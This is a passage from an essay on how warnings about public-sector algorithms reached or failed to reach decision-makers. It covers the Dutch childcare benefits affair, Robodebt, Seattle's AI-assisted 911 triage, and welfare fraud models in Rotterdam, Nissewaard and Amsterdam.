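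From 2013 Toeslagen used a risk-classification model, trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, to score new applications. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), criticised Toeslagen for not telling the reviewing officials why an application had scored highly. Without that information, the officials could hardly have noticed that nationality was affecting the scores.

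The affair's best-known case, which officials called CAF-11 Hawaï, began without the model. A team that looked for organised fraud investigated a childminding agency after health inspectors' reports supposedly showed signs of it, and Toeslagen stopped paying parents who used the agency. The most thoroughly documented warning in the affair was a legal one about these decisions, which people had made.

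### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen joined Toeslagen's staff as its legal and professional adviser in September 2016, and a manager soon asked her to look into the Hawaï case. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled in favour of one of the parents. Two days later Palmen wrote a memo concluding that the tax administration had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, traces what happened to the memo, using 38 interviews and the digital records of 53 people.

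One of Toeslagen's managers called the memo important but wanted a sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal to the Council of State and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence said only that Toeslagen could or should have made a different choice. The management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a group to negotiate with the lawyer for some of the parents.

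Palmen wanted a settlement. The group objected that the parents would then lose their right to appeal, and Toeslagen insisted on seeing proof of their childcare costs before it paid anything. The lawyer would not accept that, since demands for proof had caused much of the trouble. The talks failed, and the parents went without compensation for at least two more years.

After that the memo was very hard to find. It had no date, sender or addressee, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. Auditors missed it in 2018 because they searched only the names of files and folders, not their contents. It resurfaced in June 2019, when an employee asked a colleague not to circulate it or save it in the ministry's document system. The employee later said this was meant to keep the reconstruction of the memo's history clean.

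In 2020 an official collecting papers for a parliamentary inquiry received Palmen's memo and left it out. The inquiry had asked for documents that had reached the deputy director-general or someone more senior, and the memo had not. Members of parliament learned of it only because they found a reference to it in an old draft briefing. A researcher who looks only at what reached the top could likewise miss a warning that a manager had stopped lower down, and conclude that nobody had given one.

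In January 2021 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it fully agreed that following Palmen's advice would have prevented a great deal of misery.

### Did Dutch leaders understand?

Two parliamentary inquiries blamed other institutions as well as Toeslagen. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) examined fraud policy more broadly. It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people and warned that this could happen again. On this view, replacing the risk model would not have been enough, because parliament had passed a harsh law and the courts had long interpreted it harshly.

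Toeslagen's managers had Palmen's memo and the court ruling in March 2017. They understood at least part of the legal problem but continued to demand proof from parents. Toeslagen still believed there had been signs of fraud in the Hawaï case, so indifference does not fully explain the continued demands.

Their superiors knew less. PwC found no sign that the memo reached the minister, the state secretary (the junior minister in charge of the tax administration) or the two most senior officials before October 2020. In March 2019 the state secretary, Menno Snel, still assumed that there had been signs of fraud by both the agency and the parents. Not receiving the memo cannot fully excuse these four, because the national ombudsman had published a critical report on the case in August 2017, and officials later told PwC that the memo's content was already known from that report and the court ruling.

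New information did change their behaviour. In May 2019 a team leader reviewed the Hawaï file and found the original fraud investigation unsound. Snel heard this on 4 June, and a week later he sent parliament a rewritten letter about a solution for the parents and met some of them. Press and parliamentary pressure had been growing for months, so the review may not be the only cause. Still, his quick response suggests that Snel had lacked information, whereas the Australian departments had repeatedly avoided it.

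None of this required understanding the risk model. The memo dealt with a different problem, so it does not help establish whether leaders knew how nationality affected the scores.

### What governments have done since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would help warnings reach decision-makers. It recommended that departments attach legal advice to budget proposals and, within three months, either finalise draft advice or record why they have not. It also recommended that managers have a process for answering feedback from frontline staff, that senior officials spend some time in frontline jobs, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, reports that the government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle. By 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations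 on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

A separate inquiry into officials' conduct found that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell, had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

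Most of these measures will work only if better-informed leaders act on what they learn. None would let a compliance officer like Taylor suspend a scheme. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

The Dutch government is still compensating parents, and Palmen became the state secretary responsible for this. In September 2025 an internal memo warned that affected parents were not receiving all the relevant documents, but it never reached her, according to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. Palmen had formal authority and knew the affair as well as almost anyone, but she depended on her staff to tell her what was going wrong.

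### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Public inquiries examine serious failures. If a secretary reads a warning and quietly cancels a scheme, no inquiry follows, so these cases cannot show how often leaders listen to warnings. They also cannot show how often warnings are mistaken. In the earlier invented example, 180 of 260 staff warnings were false alarms. An inquiry that looked only at the faulty systems would find the 80 correct warnings and might see no good reason for a director to have hesitated.

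Macdonald lists more than a dozen warnings about Robodebt between 2014 and 2019. They look more overwhelming together than they would have at the time, because they went to different people over five years and the first ones were less certain than the court's declaration. The DSS lawyer wrote in 2014 that averaging "may not" fit the law, and some forms of averaging were lawful. Palmen's memo was also less complete than its reputation suggests, because it did not dispute the fraud investigation that the team leader found unsound in 2019.

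The argument that the problems in Australia were clear only in hindsight is weak for the period after January 2017. By then the complaints were public and specific, and DHS could have tested them by comparing a sample of averaged debts with payslips. The evidence for the earlier period has a permanent gap because Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary who linked Withnell to Campbell, died before the hearings began and nobody could ask her what she had told Campbell about the legal advice.

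## City systems that kept running despite doubts

The Australian and Dutch inquiries could demand private emails and question ministers. Local systems rarely face inquiries with those powers, and most of the evidence about them comes from reporters, auditors and occasional lawsuits. Systems in Seattle, Baltimore County, Gothenburg and San Diego all kept running after somebody had seen a problem, or easily could have, but different obstacles kept that person from stopping them.

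### Seattle's emergency calls

When someone in Seattle calls 911 about a medical problem, software from the Danish company Corti analyses the conversation with the fire department's dispatcher as it happens. If it classes the problem as minor, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests transferring the caller to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange an online consultation, send the caller to a clinic in an Uber or order an ambulance.

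In 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the fire department about using AI on medical calls. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias based on traits such as race and gender, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that her memo named accents and disabilities as well as race. She recommended several safeguards, including a plan for sharing details with the public, but the department apparently did almost nothing about them.

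It was reasonable to worry about accents. Speech software usually makes more mistakes with voices that were rare in its training data, and the department's 2019 agreement with Corti described an application that would analyse voices and "listen for intonation". A caller whose speech is hard to transcribe, or who describes severe pain in a flat voice, might seem less ill than she is.

Her warning, however, was about an experiment in which Corti tested whether its software could recognise cardiac arrest. Danish research suggested it could do so faster than dispatchers, but with more false alarms. The department did not start the live prompts until December 2023, and the nurse line they recommend did not exist until 2022. The change of purpose made her warning more important, because a false alarm about cardiac arrest sends help that nobody needs, whereas a mistaken transfer to the nurse line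 can delay help for someone who needs it.

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told The Seattle Times in May 2026 that the true figure was 32 per cent. Neither figure measures whether callers were better off. The additional callers sent to the nurse line may never have needed an ambulance, or some may have needed one urgently, and finding out would require checking what happened to them.

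The department had no measures of this kind to share in May 2026. It may have been able to produce them, because two months earlier Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) had announced software, developed with the department and the University of Washington, that links 911 dispatch records with medical outcomes. But when the nurse line opened, the department changed AMR's contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from the city's time standards. The city stopped tracking those ambulances, so an important piece of information was missing.

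Beekman (2026), in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*, describes the case of Pamela Hogan, 71, who in 2022 waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. Her estate alleged that she died without receiving care, and AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026. Her call came before the live prompts, so it is not evidence against Corti's software, but it is a reason to find out whether the software sends other callers into the same queue.

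No one in Seattle had all the relevant knowledge. The technology officer knew the research on bias, Sayre knew how dispatchers had responded to the prompts, and Corti knew how its model worked. The fire chief could have turned the prompts off, and the mayor could have told him to. The easiest requirement for a halt was a fallback, because dispatchers had worked without prompts until December 2023. The contract is less clear, because fire officials could not describe their current contracts with Corti, though The Seattle Times put the annual cost at about $260,000.

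The technology officer could recommend safeguards but had no way to make the department respond. It seems that nobody had to adopt the safeguards, or give a reason for rejecting them, before the system went live.

### Who decides whether Seattle's surveillance law applies

Seattle's Surveillance Ordinance, first passed in 2017, requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) describes the current procedure. Before a department acquires new software that is not on the city's standard list, its staff must submit an assessment. The city's privacy office then checks whether the technology meets the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology. If it does and no exemption applies, the department must prepare a Surveillance Impact Report for the council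 to approve. Every quarter, the chief technology officer sends the council a list of everything the office reviewed, with the reasons for its decisions.

The privacy office received 105 requests between April and June 2026. Only one led to a new impact report, for drones that the fire department wanted to use at emergencies. The department therefore knew how to use the procedure.

It is debatable whether the ordinance covers Corti's prompts. Its definition covers only technology whose primary purpose is to observe or analyse what identifiable people do, in a way likely to raise concerns about matters such as civil liberties or racial equity. One exemption is for data that people provide knowingly and voluntarily. The department could argue that the software is meant to sort calls rather than watch people, and that callers volunteer their symptoms. But callers did not know that software was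 analysing how they spoke, so they can hardly have volunteered data about their speech.

Constantin (2026), in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, reports that the department gave a different reason: the tool does not store audio or identify callers. If that is accurate, it addresses some privacy worries but not the technology officer's concern, because software can treat people with certain accents worse without knowing their names or keeping a recording. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told The Seattle Times that he did not know "how you escape a surveillance review".

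The city had also applied the ordinance to more ordinary dispatch software. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022) examined the fire department's computer-aided dispatch system for the city auditor. That system recommends which units to send, based on the caller's location and reported problem. It is hard to see why this system should need a review if software that recommends a nurse instead of an ambulance does not.

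The greater weakness is that the privacy office can judge only what the department submits, and staff submit technology when they are about to acquire it. Corti's software had been in the department for years before it began to influence live calls. The city requires another review when a technology gains new uses, but it defines a new use as one missing from the existing impact report, and Corti had no such report. A department that skips the first review can therefore miss the later ones too.

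The council has recourse only if someone outside the department finds out. The chief technology officer must tell the council about any technology that a department acquired outside the procedure, and the city can change a determination because of new information or council action.

The Urbanist reports that a newer city policy on AI requires employees to complete a racial equity assessment before using AI in a new way, and makes the chief technology officer responsible for enforcement. That requirement resembles what the technology officer had wanted in 2019. It came too late for the prompts that were already live, though the mayor's office said in June 2026 that it would also develop a way to reassess AI that the city had already authorised.

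### The fire department's defence

The department's main defence is that dispatchers make every decision. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told The Seattle Times that dispatchers could ignore the prompts without penalty. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, made the same point to a council committee in September 2026, and added that the nurse line existed because "we only have so many units to go out the door". An ambulance sent to someone with a minor complaint is unavailable to someone having a stroke, so sending too few callers to the nurse line also harms patients.

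Sayre's own findings partly support this. He had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but this did not happen. If dispatchers had obeyed the software, their rates should have moved closer together, so they were probably still using their own judgement. But greater consistency was also the department's stated reason for introducing the prompts. Staff's freedom to ignore the prompts may be why the system missed that goal, which makes it awkward to cite that freedom in the system's defence.

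Dispatchers also cannot detect the kind of fault the technology officer feared, because each handles one call at a time and rarely learns how it ended. A dispatcher might override a bad prompt every week without noticing if bad prompts were more common for callers with Vietnamese or Somali accents. Somebody would have to compare prompts and outcomes across thousands of calls to find such a pattern, and only the department and Corti have the records.

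The council's hearing focused on other issues. Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, called oversight of ambulances ordered by nurses "the main to-do item". Rob Saka, another member, approved of leaving the decision with dispatchers and, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026), wanted humans involved "end to end in the journey". Officials told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program but did not immediately share details.

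These priorities were sensible given what the committee members probably knew. Hours of waiting are easy to understand and had already led to a lawsuit. The 2019 warning became public only two months later, in November, so members may have questioned the chief without knowing that a city specialist had warned about bias seven years earlier. The members also learned how little control the city had kept over the nurse line. AMR had signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and Scoggins said that tracking its waits would require the company's agreement. "We haven't asked that question," he told Beekman.

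The prompts were still in use in early November 2026, when experts called on the city to suspend them until it had completed a public evaluation. No one has established whether the prompts are biased. An evaluation could resolve much of this uncertainty if it compared callers by language and disability and followed them after the transfer. Measuring only how many ambulances the city had saved would not answer the 2019 question.

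Disclosure has improved. Lombard promised that the department would be open about AI from then on, and it has since published an assessment of another Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. According to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the software, patients can refuse it, and staff check the transcript before anything enters the medical record. The assessment discusses transcription errors, jobs and energy use. Despite the previous warning, it does not mention racial bias or accents, which would cause the most obvious trouble in transcription.

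Mayor Katie Wilson has been more cautious about police cameras. In November 2026, she moved ahead with turning some on, but only after an audit of the police centre that uses them, according to KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026). The fire department's AI, by contrast, kept running during its evaluation. This may be partly because switching off a system already in use changes staff's work immediately, while leaving a new one off does not.

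### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, software that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Staff at the vendor, Omnilert, looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and passed it to the school system's safety team. According to the school system's timeline, the safety team recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert within two minutes.

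The principal had also received the alert but had not seen the cancellation. Eleven minutes later she reported a possible weapon to the school's police officer, who asked the local precinct for help. Armed officers arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him.

In this case, the people who understood the error also had the authority to correct it, and they did so quickly. Their decision closed the alert in the software, but it did not bind the principal, who could still call the police, or the police, who had to respond to what she told them. The gap between competence and authority appeared later, because the safety team knew about the error but the principal had the right to act.

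The principal's choice was reasonable if she believed that the alert was still open. The threshold calculation for a halt also applies to calling the police. If ignoring a real gun were 1,000 times as bad as a needless call, she should call whenever the chance of a gun was above about 0.1 per cent. An alert that two sets of reviewers appeared to have left open would easily pass that threshold, but a cancelled alert might not.

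An inspector general who reviewed the incident made findings about training, who received the alerts and how the messages were designed. All three affect whether a cancellation works. People who have practised only how to respond to an alert may not think to look for a second message. A cancellation also has to reach everyone who received the alert and could act on it, and it has to be at least as noticeable as the alert. If a phone sounds an alarm for a gun and then quietly updates a line of text to cancel it, its owner will sometimes still believe there is a gun.

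Sending alerts only to the safety team until someone has checked them would remove this problem, but if the gun is real, the principal loses two minutes in which she could have locked the doors. Another possibility is to send her the alert at once and require her to telephone the safety team before she reports it. This would give the team's decision some force, and she could still call for help immediately if she had seen a weapon herself.

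The superintendent said afterwards that the program had done what it was supposed to do, and Omnilert told the BBC that the system had operated as designed. Both statements are defensible if the system consists only of cameras, software and reviewers. But armed officers searched a teenager whom the safety team had already cleared, so the system failed if it also includes the people who act on the alerts. What an organisation counts as part of the system determines which faults it looks for. For example, a vendor that measures only how fast reviewers close false alerts would record this case as a success.

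The safety team could override a single alert, but the school system's leaders were responsible for deciding whether to keep the software. They would need to know how many alerts are false, how many guns the cameras have found, and how often a cancelled alert has still reached the police.

### School places in Gothenburg

In the spring of 2020, the Swedish city of Gothenburg used software to assign children to schools. Swedish law lets parents ask for a particular school, and the city must normally agree unless this would deny another child a place near home. The software therefore had to compare distances for thousands of children, but it measured them in a straight line instead of along a route that a child could walk.

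Using straight-line distance matters a great deal in Gothenburg because a wide river divides the city. A girl living near the bank, for example, might have one school 900 metres away across the river, which is a five-kilometre walk over the nearest bridge, and another on her own side that is a 1.5-kilometre walk. The software would treat the school across the river as closer and might send her there. The city did send hundreds of children to schools that were unreasonably far away or hard to reach.

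The error also affects other children. If the girl takes a place across the river, a child who lives beside that school may have to go elsewhere and in turn displace another child. Moving the girl back does not automatically fix the other placements. To correct the mistake properly, the city would have had to rerun the whole allocation with walking distances before families made plans around the first result.

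*When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms* (Kronblad, Essén and Mähring, 2024) traces what happened next. Kronblad was one of the parents affected and took the city to court, so the account comes partly from a litigant, though one who could observe the case unusually closely. City officials could see the list of placements and read the complaints, but they could not readily explain how the software had reached a particular result. They treated its output as an ordinary administrative decision. Parents could appeal against their own child's placement, but a successful appeal moved only that child.

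The court case was meant to challenge the whole allocation. The judges could examine the decision and the documents the parties submitted, but they did not examine the software. They left the complainant to prove that the allocation was unlawful, while the city kept the code and its instructions. She could show that particular results looked absurd, but to prove what the software had done to everyone, she needed evidence that she did not have and the court did not demand.

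Kronblad, Essén and Mähring describe this as several layers of black-boxing. Officials could not see the rule in the software, parents could not see the software behind the officials' decision, and the legal procedure kept the software from the judges' view. Each institution could assume that another had checked the method. Their account is persuasive, but the rule was very simple, and nobody needed to understand machine learning to see the problem, which was that children cannot walk across a river.

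For the same reason, the city could have found the fault without reading any code. An official could have taken 50 addresses near the water, looked up the walking routes on a map and compared them with the software's choices. The judges could have asked the city to do this or appointed someone to do it. So the claim that nobody could examine the system describes the procedures people followed better than it describes what was technically possible.

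Timing also worked against the parents, because once children have settled into their schools, a court ruling a year later can do little to halt the allocation. A city might avoid this by testing such software on the previous year's applicants before sending any letters.

### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's city council approved its streetlight project in December 2016, mainly to save energy. The city would replace thousands of old lamps with LEDs and fit about 3,000 of the lights with sensors from Current, a General Electric subsidiary. The sensors would rely partly on cameras to count cars, find empty parking spaces and collect other data that the city hoped developers would turn into apps.

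The council therefore did not think it was voting on a police surveillance system. Police began retrieving footage from the streetlights in 2018 to investigate serious crimes, and most residents learned of it only the following year. The hardware did not have to change, because a camera that counts cars also records people walking past.

In 2016 the council received the proposal as an infrastructure project, with figures for electricity and maintenance. A council member could have worked out from the word "camera" that the system had other uses, but she had little reason to try. The engineers who designed the sensors and, later, the police were best placed to see those uses.

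After protests, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had a law on surveillance technology. By then the mayor had the information and the authority, and was willing to act, but the city could not turn off the cameras separately from the streetlights. Each camera shared a power supply with its lamp, so cutting the power would also have darkened the street. The city could stop its own staff from accessing the footage, but the cameras stayed on.

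How serious this was depends on why residents objected to the cameras. Ending police access gave those who worried about police searching the footage most of what they wanted, but it changed very little for those who did not want a network of cameras recording them at all. They now had to trust the city not to restore access and Ubicquia, the company that ran the devices, not to use what the devices collected.

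Sending workers to remove or cover the cameras on more than 3,000 lights would have been expensive, and the city would have paid for it on top of what it already owed for the project. A separate power circuit, or a remote command that disabled the camera and left the lamp on, would have cost far less if the city had asked for it in 2016. The city did not ask because the council thought it was buying lamps and did not expect to need a way to turn off cameras.

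San Diego later passed a surveillance ordinance, and in 2023 the council used it to approve new streetlight cameras with number-plate readers. Privacy campaigners had hoped for a different outcome, but the decision fits the democratic defence of generalist authority much better than the 2016 vote does, because this time council members knew they were deciding about police cameras.

### Comparing the four breaks

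| Place | Who could recognise the problem | Who could stop it | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | A city technology officer, in 2019 | Fire chief or mayor | Her advice had no force |
| Baltimore County | Safety team, within two minutes | Safety team for the alert; principal for the call to police | The principal acted without the cancellation |
| Gothenburg | Parents, from individual results | School officials or the courts | Nobody with authority examined the software |
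| San Diego | Engineers and police; later the public | Mayor | No way to turn off the cameras without the lamps |

A remedy for one of these cases would often not have helped in another. Seattle could have required the fire department to answer the technology officer in writing before it launched the prompts. That rule would not have helped in Baltimore County, where nobody disputed the safety team's judgement. Better training for officials might have led Gothenburg to test its software, but it would not have let San Diego's mayor turn off a camera and leave the lamp on. A legal duty of human oversight may not address these differences if it requires only that somebody be able to intervene. Seattle's dispatchers could intervene in individual calls, and Baltimore County's reviewers could intervene in individual alerts.

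The cases also differ in whether leaders lacked knowledge or will. The principal seems to have lacked only knowledge, which a message would have supplied. San Diego's mayor gave the order but found that it did less than intended. Gothenburg seems closer to a lack of will, like the Australian departments that avoided a clear legal answer, because the city kept defending an allocation whose basic rule it could have checked on a map. Seattle is the hardest to classify. Fire officials may have read the 2019 memo and judged the risk small, or the people who launched the prompts four years later may never have seen it. The department's 2023 records would show which happened, if anyone wrote down why the safeguards were dropped.

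These four systems, like those that public inquiries examine, became known because something went wrong or a reporter kept asking about them. They therefore do not show how many city systems have similar weaknesses or how often such warnings turn out to be wrong.

The repairs differ most in when a city has to make them. Seattle can still measure what its prompts do, and a school system needs only an afternoon to change who receives an alert. Gothenburg had only the months between the spring allocation and the start of the school year to act. San Diego's best opportunity was the 2016 purchase, two years before the police began using the cameras.

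## City systems that were stopped, and who stopped them

Some cities have stopped an AI system completely. Rotterdam, Nissewaard and Amsterdam each abandoned a model used to detect errors or fraud in welfare, and New York's new mayor ended a chatbot that had advised businesses to break the law. In all four places, evidence of a fault reached somebody who could act on it. The evidence came from auditors in Rotterdam, a research institute in Nissewaard, the city's own pilot in Amsterdam and reporters in New York. New York took almost two years to act.

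### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and cannot regularly interview them all. In 2017 it began using a machine-learning model from the consultancy Accenture to choose whom to investigate, and in 2018 the city took over the model's development. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the version the city used in 2020 and 2021.

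The developers trained the model on 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. The model used 315 inputs per person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and the length of their last relationship. Training produced 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person. Each new tree corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and together the trees gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and chose whom to investigate from the top tenth, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some only had to show bank statements, while others received home visits, during which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

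Caseworkers supplied some of the data without knowing how the model used it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) gives the example of a field for general comments. The software recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so a note that someone showed a desire to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual did not mention this.

The city's specialists did not fully understand the data either. The model used a numerical code for each person's language, and about half the people in the training data had the code 0. When reporters asked what 0 meant, Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city did not know.

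### The audits and the suspension

De Rotte also said that the city had tested whether the model picked out some groups more than others, and found that it did. The city changed the inputs four times. Yet in 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". He may never have seen the tests, or he may have seen them and thought that only the direct use of ethnicity counted as bias.

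Two audits made that position harder to defend. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's internal auditors delivered advice on the model in February 2021, which a director in the welfare department had requested. Two months later Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's independent audit office, published a more critical report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It found that nobody had final responsibility for the city's algorithms and that developers and users did not coordinate enough. The audit office could not trace how staff had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and it warned that a proxy for low literacy among the model's inputs might bias the results. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

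The director's request shows a manager looking for bad news, whereas Australia's social services department left a law firm's opinion on Robodebt in draft. The audit office's report also reached people outside the administration. Within days FNV (2021), a trade union federation, joined a civil rights group in asking the council to suspend the profiling until its legality was clear. They reminded the council of its 2019 debate about SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud that the mayor had stopped using because of legal doubts.

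Sources disagree about when Rotterdam stopped using the model. Braun and colleagues date the suspension to mid-2021 and Pulitzer Center to late 2021, while *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, gives February 2022. Some of these dates may refer to the last scores and others to the last interviews or the formal end. Whichever date is correct, the city stopped within about a year of the first audit, after at least four years of use.

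Rotterdam could stop using its system fairly easily. The city had always chosen some people at random and others through themed investigations, so staff could carry on with a random sample. Accenture's contract had ended in 2018, and the city did not need a vendor's permission to stop.

The council then commissioned a replacement. This time the data scientists planned to train the model only on people the city had chosen at random, so that old habits about whom to suspect would not carry over. They also wanted to be able to explain each person's score. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the team also included privacy specialists, a policy adviser and line managers. The alderman and the official in charge of the process would decide whether to use the model by comparing it with standards developed during the trial phase. The city paused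 the work in June 2023 and later gave it up because it could not rule out bias.

This second decision is a better example than the first of specialists and decision-makers working together, because the specialists found the problem before the model had scored anyone for an investigation. But the public register would still badly mislead a council member who relied on it. Its entry states that the old model did not process age, whereas Braun and colleagues found in the city's own evaluations that age was by far the model's most important input.

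### What reporters found by testing the model

Braun and colleagues spent nearly two years obtaining the material for their tests. Rotterdam gave them the source code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data. It then disclosed much of that data by accident, in the code behind some charts.

To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the data, marked everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and compared the scores. They were looking for a property called controlled statistical parity:

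P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means that a person scores in the top tenth, G is their group and C is all their other characteristics. The equation holds if changing only the group leaves the chance of a top-tenth score unchanged. It did not hold in Rotterdam's model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to score in the top tenth, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the reporters changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score in the top tenth as someone with the opposite profile. The model also gave young people higher scores, though its training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

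These tests do not show whether the model was wrong about the groups it picked out. The city withheld the results of past investigations, so the reporters could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often. Even if they had, selecting people by such characteristics may be unlawful or unfair.

The model's accuracy is also open to interpretation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at one of the city's performance charts and called the results "essentially random guessing". The city's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, about 21 per cent had broken some rule, so a 50 per cent improvement would raise that to about 32 per cent, or roughly 105 more cases per 1,000 investigations. "Random guessing" seems too harsh, although many of those cases would be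 honest mistakes on a form. Deciding whether 105 corrections justify the unequal burden is an alderman's job, and Moti would have needed both figures to do it.

The reporters published their findings in March 2023. van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, credit the reporters with ending the model, but a table in the same chapter lists it as in use from 2018 to 2021. The reporting may have influenced the decision three months later to drop the replacement, but the city was already examining the replacement for bias.

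### Nissewaard asks for a second opinion

Nissewaard is a much smaller municipality near Rotterdam. Its staff used to check welfare claims by comparing case files with tips from the public and records from other agencies, which took three hours per file, according to Gemeente Nissewaard's *Functionaris gegevensbescherming over gebruik algoritmen*. To save time, the municipality hired Totta Data Lab, an Amsterdam company whose software estimated the risk of fraud or other irregularities for each recipient.

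De Ingenieur's *Algorithm predicts welfare fraud* reports that two to five of the ten cases Totta's software ranked highest led to sanctions. To judge that result, a municipality would need to know how many sanctions ten randomly chosen cases would produce. Random checks in Rotterdam found irregularities in about two cases out of ten, so the lower end of Totta's range might be no better than chance. The comparison is rough, since not every irregularity leads to a sanction and Totta was looking for fraud that regular checks had missed.

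Nissewaard had assessed the risks to privacy before it sought outside help. The municipality's privacy officer, a welfare policy officer and the chief information security officer wrote the assessment, *DPIA Data analyse opsporing misbruik en fraude Participatiewet* (Buis, Schipper and Slavenburg, 2020). People in those jobs can judge whether the municipality may use the data and whether it is secure, but they are less likely to know how to test a predictive model. The vendor, Totta Data Lab, prohibited sharing its description of the model, *Technische documentatie voorspelmodel bijstandsfraude* (2020), with third parties without its written permission. Such a restriction could discourage a municipality from asking anyone else to examine the model.

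Nissewaard commissioned TNO, a Dutch research institute for applied science, to examine the system. In an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), a junior minister summarised two of TNO's conclusions: the system gave different outcomes for the same input, and it was hard to check whether Totta was meeting requirements on matters such as transparency. Those conclusions led the municipality to stop using the system in July 2021.

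The first conclusion comes from giving the program the same records twice and comparing the results. Machine-learning software often uses random numbers during training, so small differences between two trained versions can be harmless. They matter much more when a cut-off decides whom the municipality investigates. If a claimant ranks 40th in one run and 400th in the next, her chance of being investigated depends partly on luck, and nobody can give her a good reason for it.

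An alderman doesn't need statistics to see the problem when a model gives the same person two different scores. Even the American privacy specialist who could not interpret an R-squared would have understood it. TNO only had to show that the municipality could not rely on the scores or check how the vendor produced them. Showing that the model discriminated or had harmed particular people would have required far more data.

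Nissewaard could also afford to stop. Checking 1,000 files by hand at three hours each would take 3,000 hours, or roughly two full-time employees working for a year. That is a real expense for a small municipality, but stopping would not interrupt anybody's benefits.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a welfare model, Smart Check, that would avoid the faults found elsewhere. It screened new welfare applications and marked those that seemed to need further investigation. An employee in the enforcement department then checked these, according to the Algorithm Register. The model used 15 inputs, compared with Rotterdam's 315.

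*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes how the city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, age and nationality. The city chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a data scientist can see why an application scored highly. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

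The developers also decided beforehand that fairness meant the burden of needless investigations should fall equally on different groups. Leaving out nationality did not achieve this, because other inputs can be related to nationality. In early tests the model wrongly flagged too many applications from migrants. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less. The differences between groups shrank, and the city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

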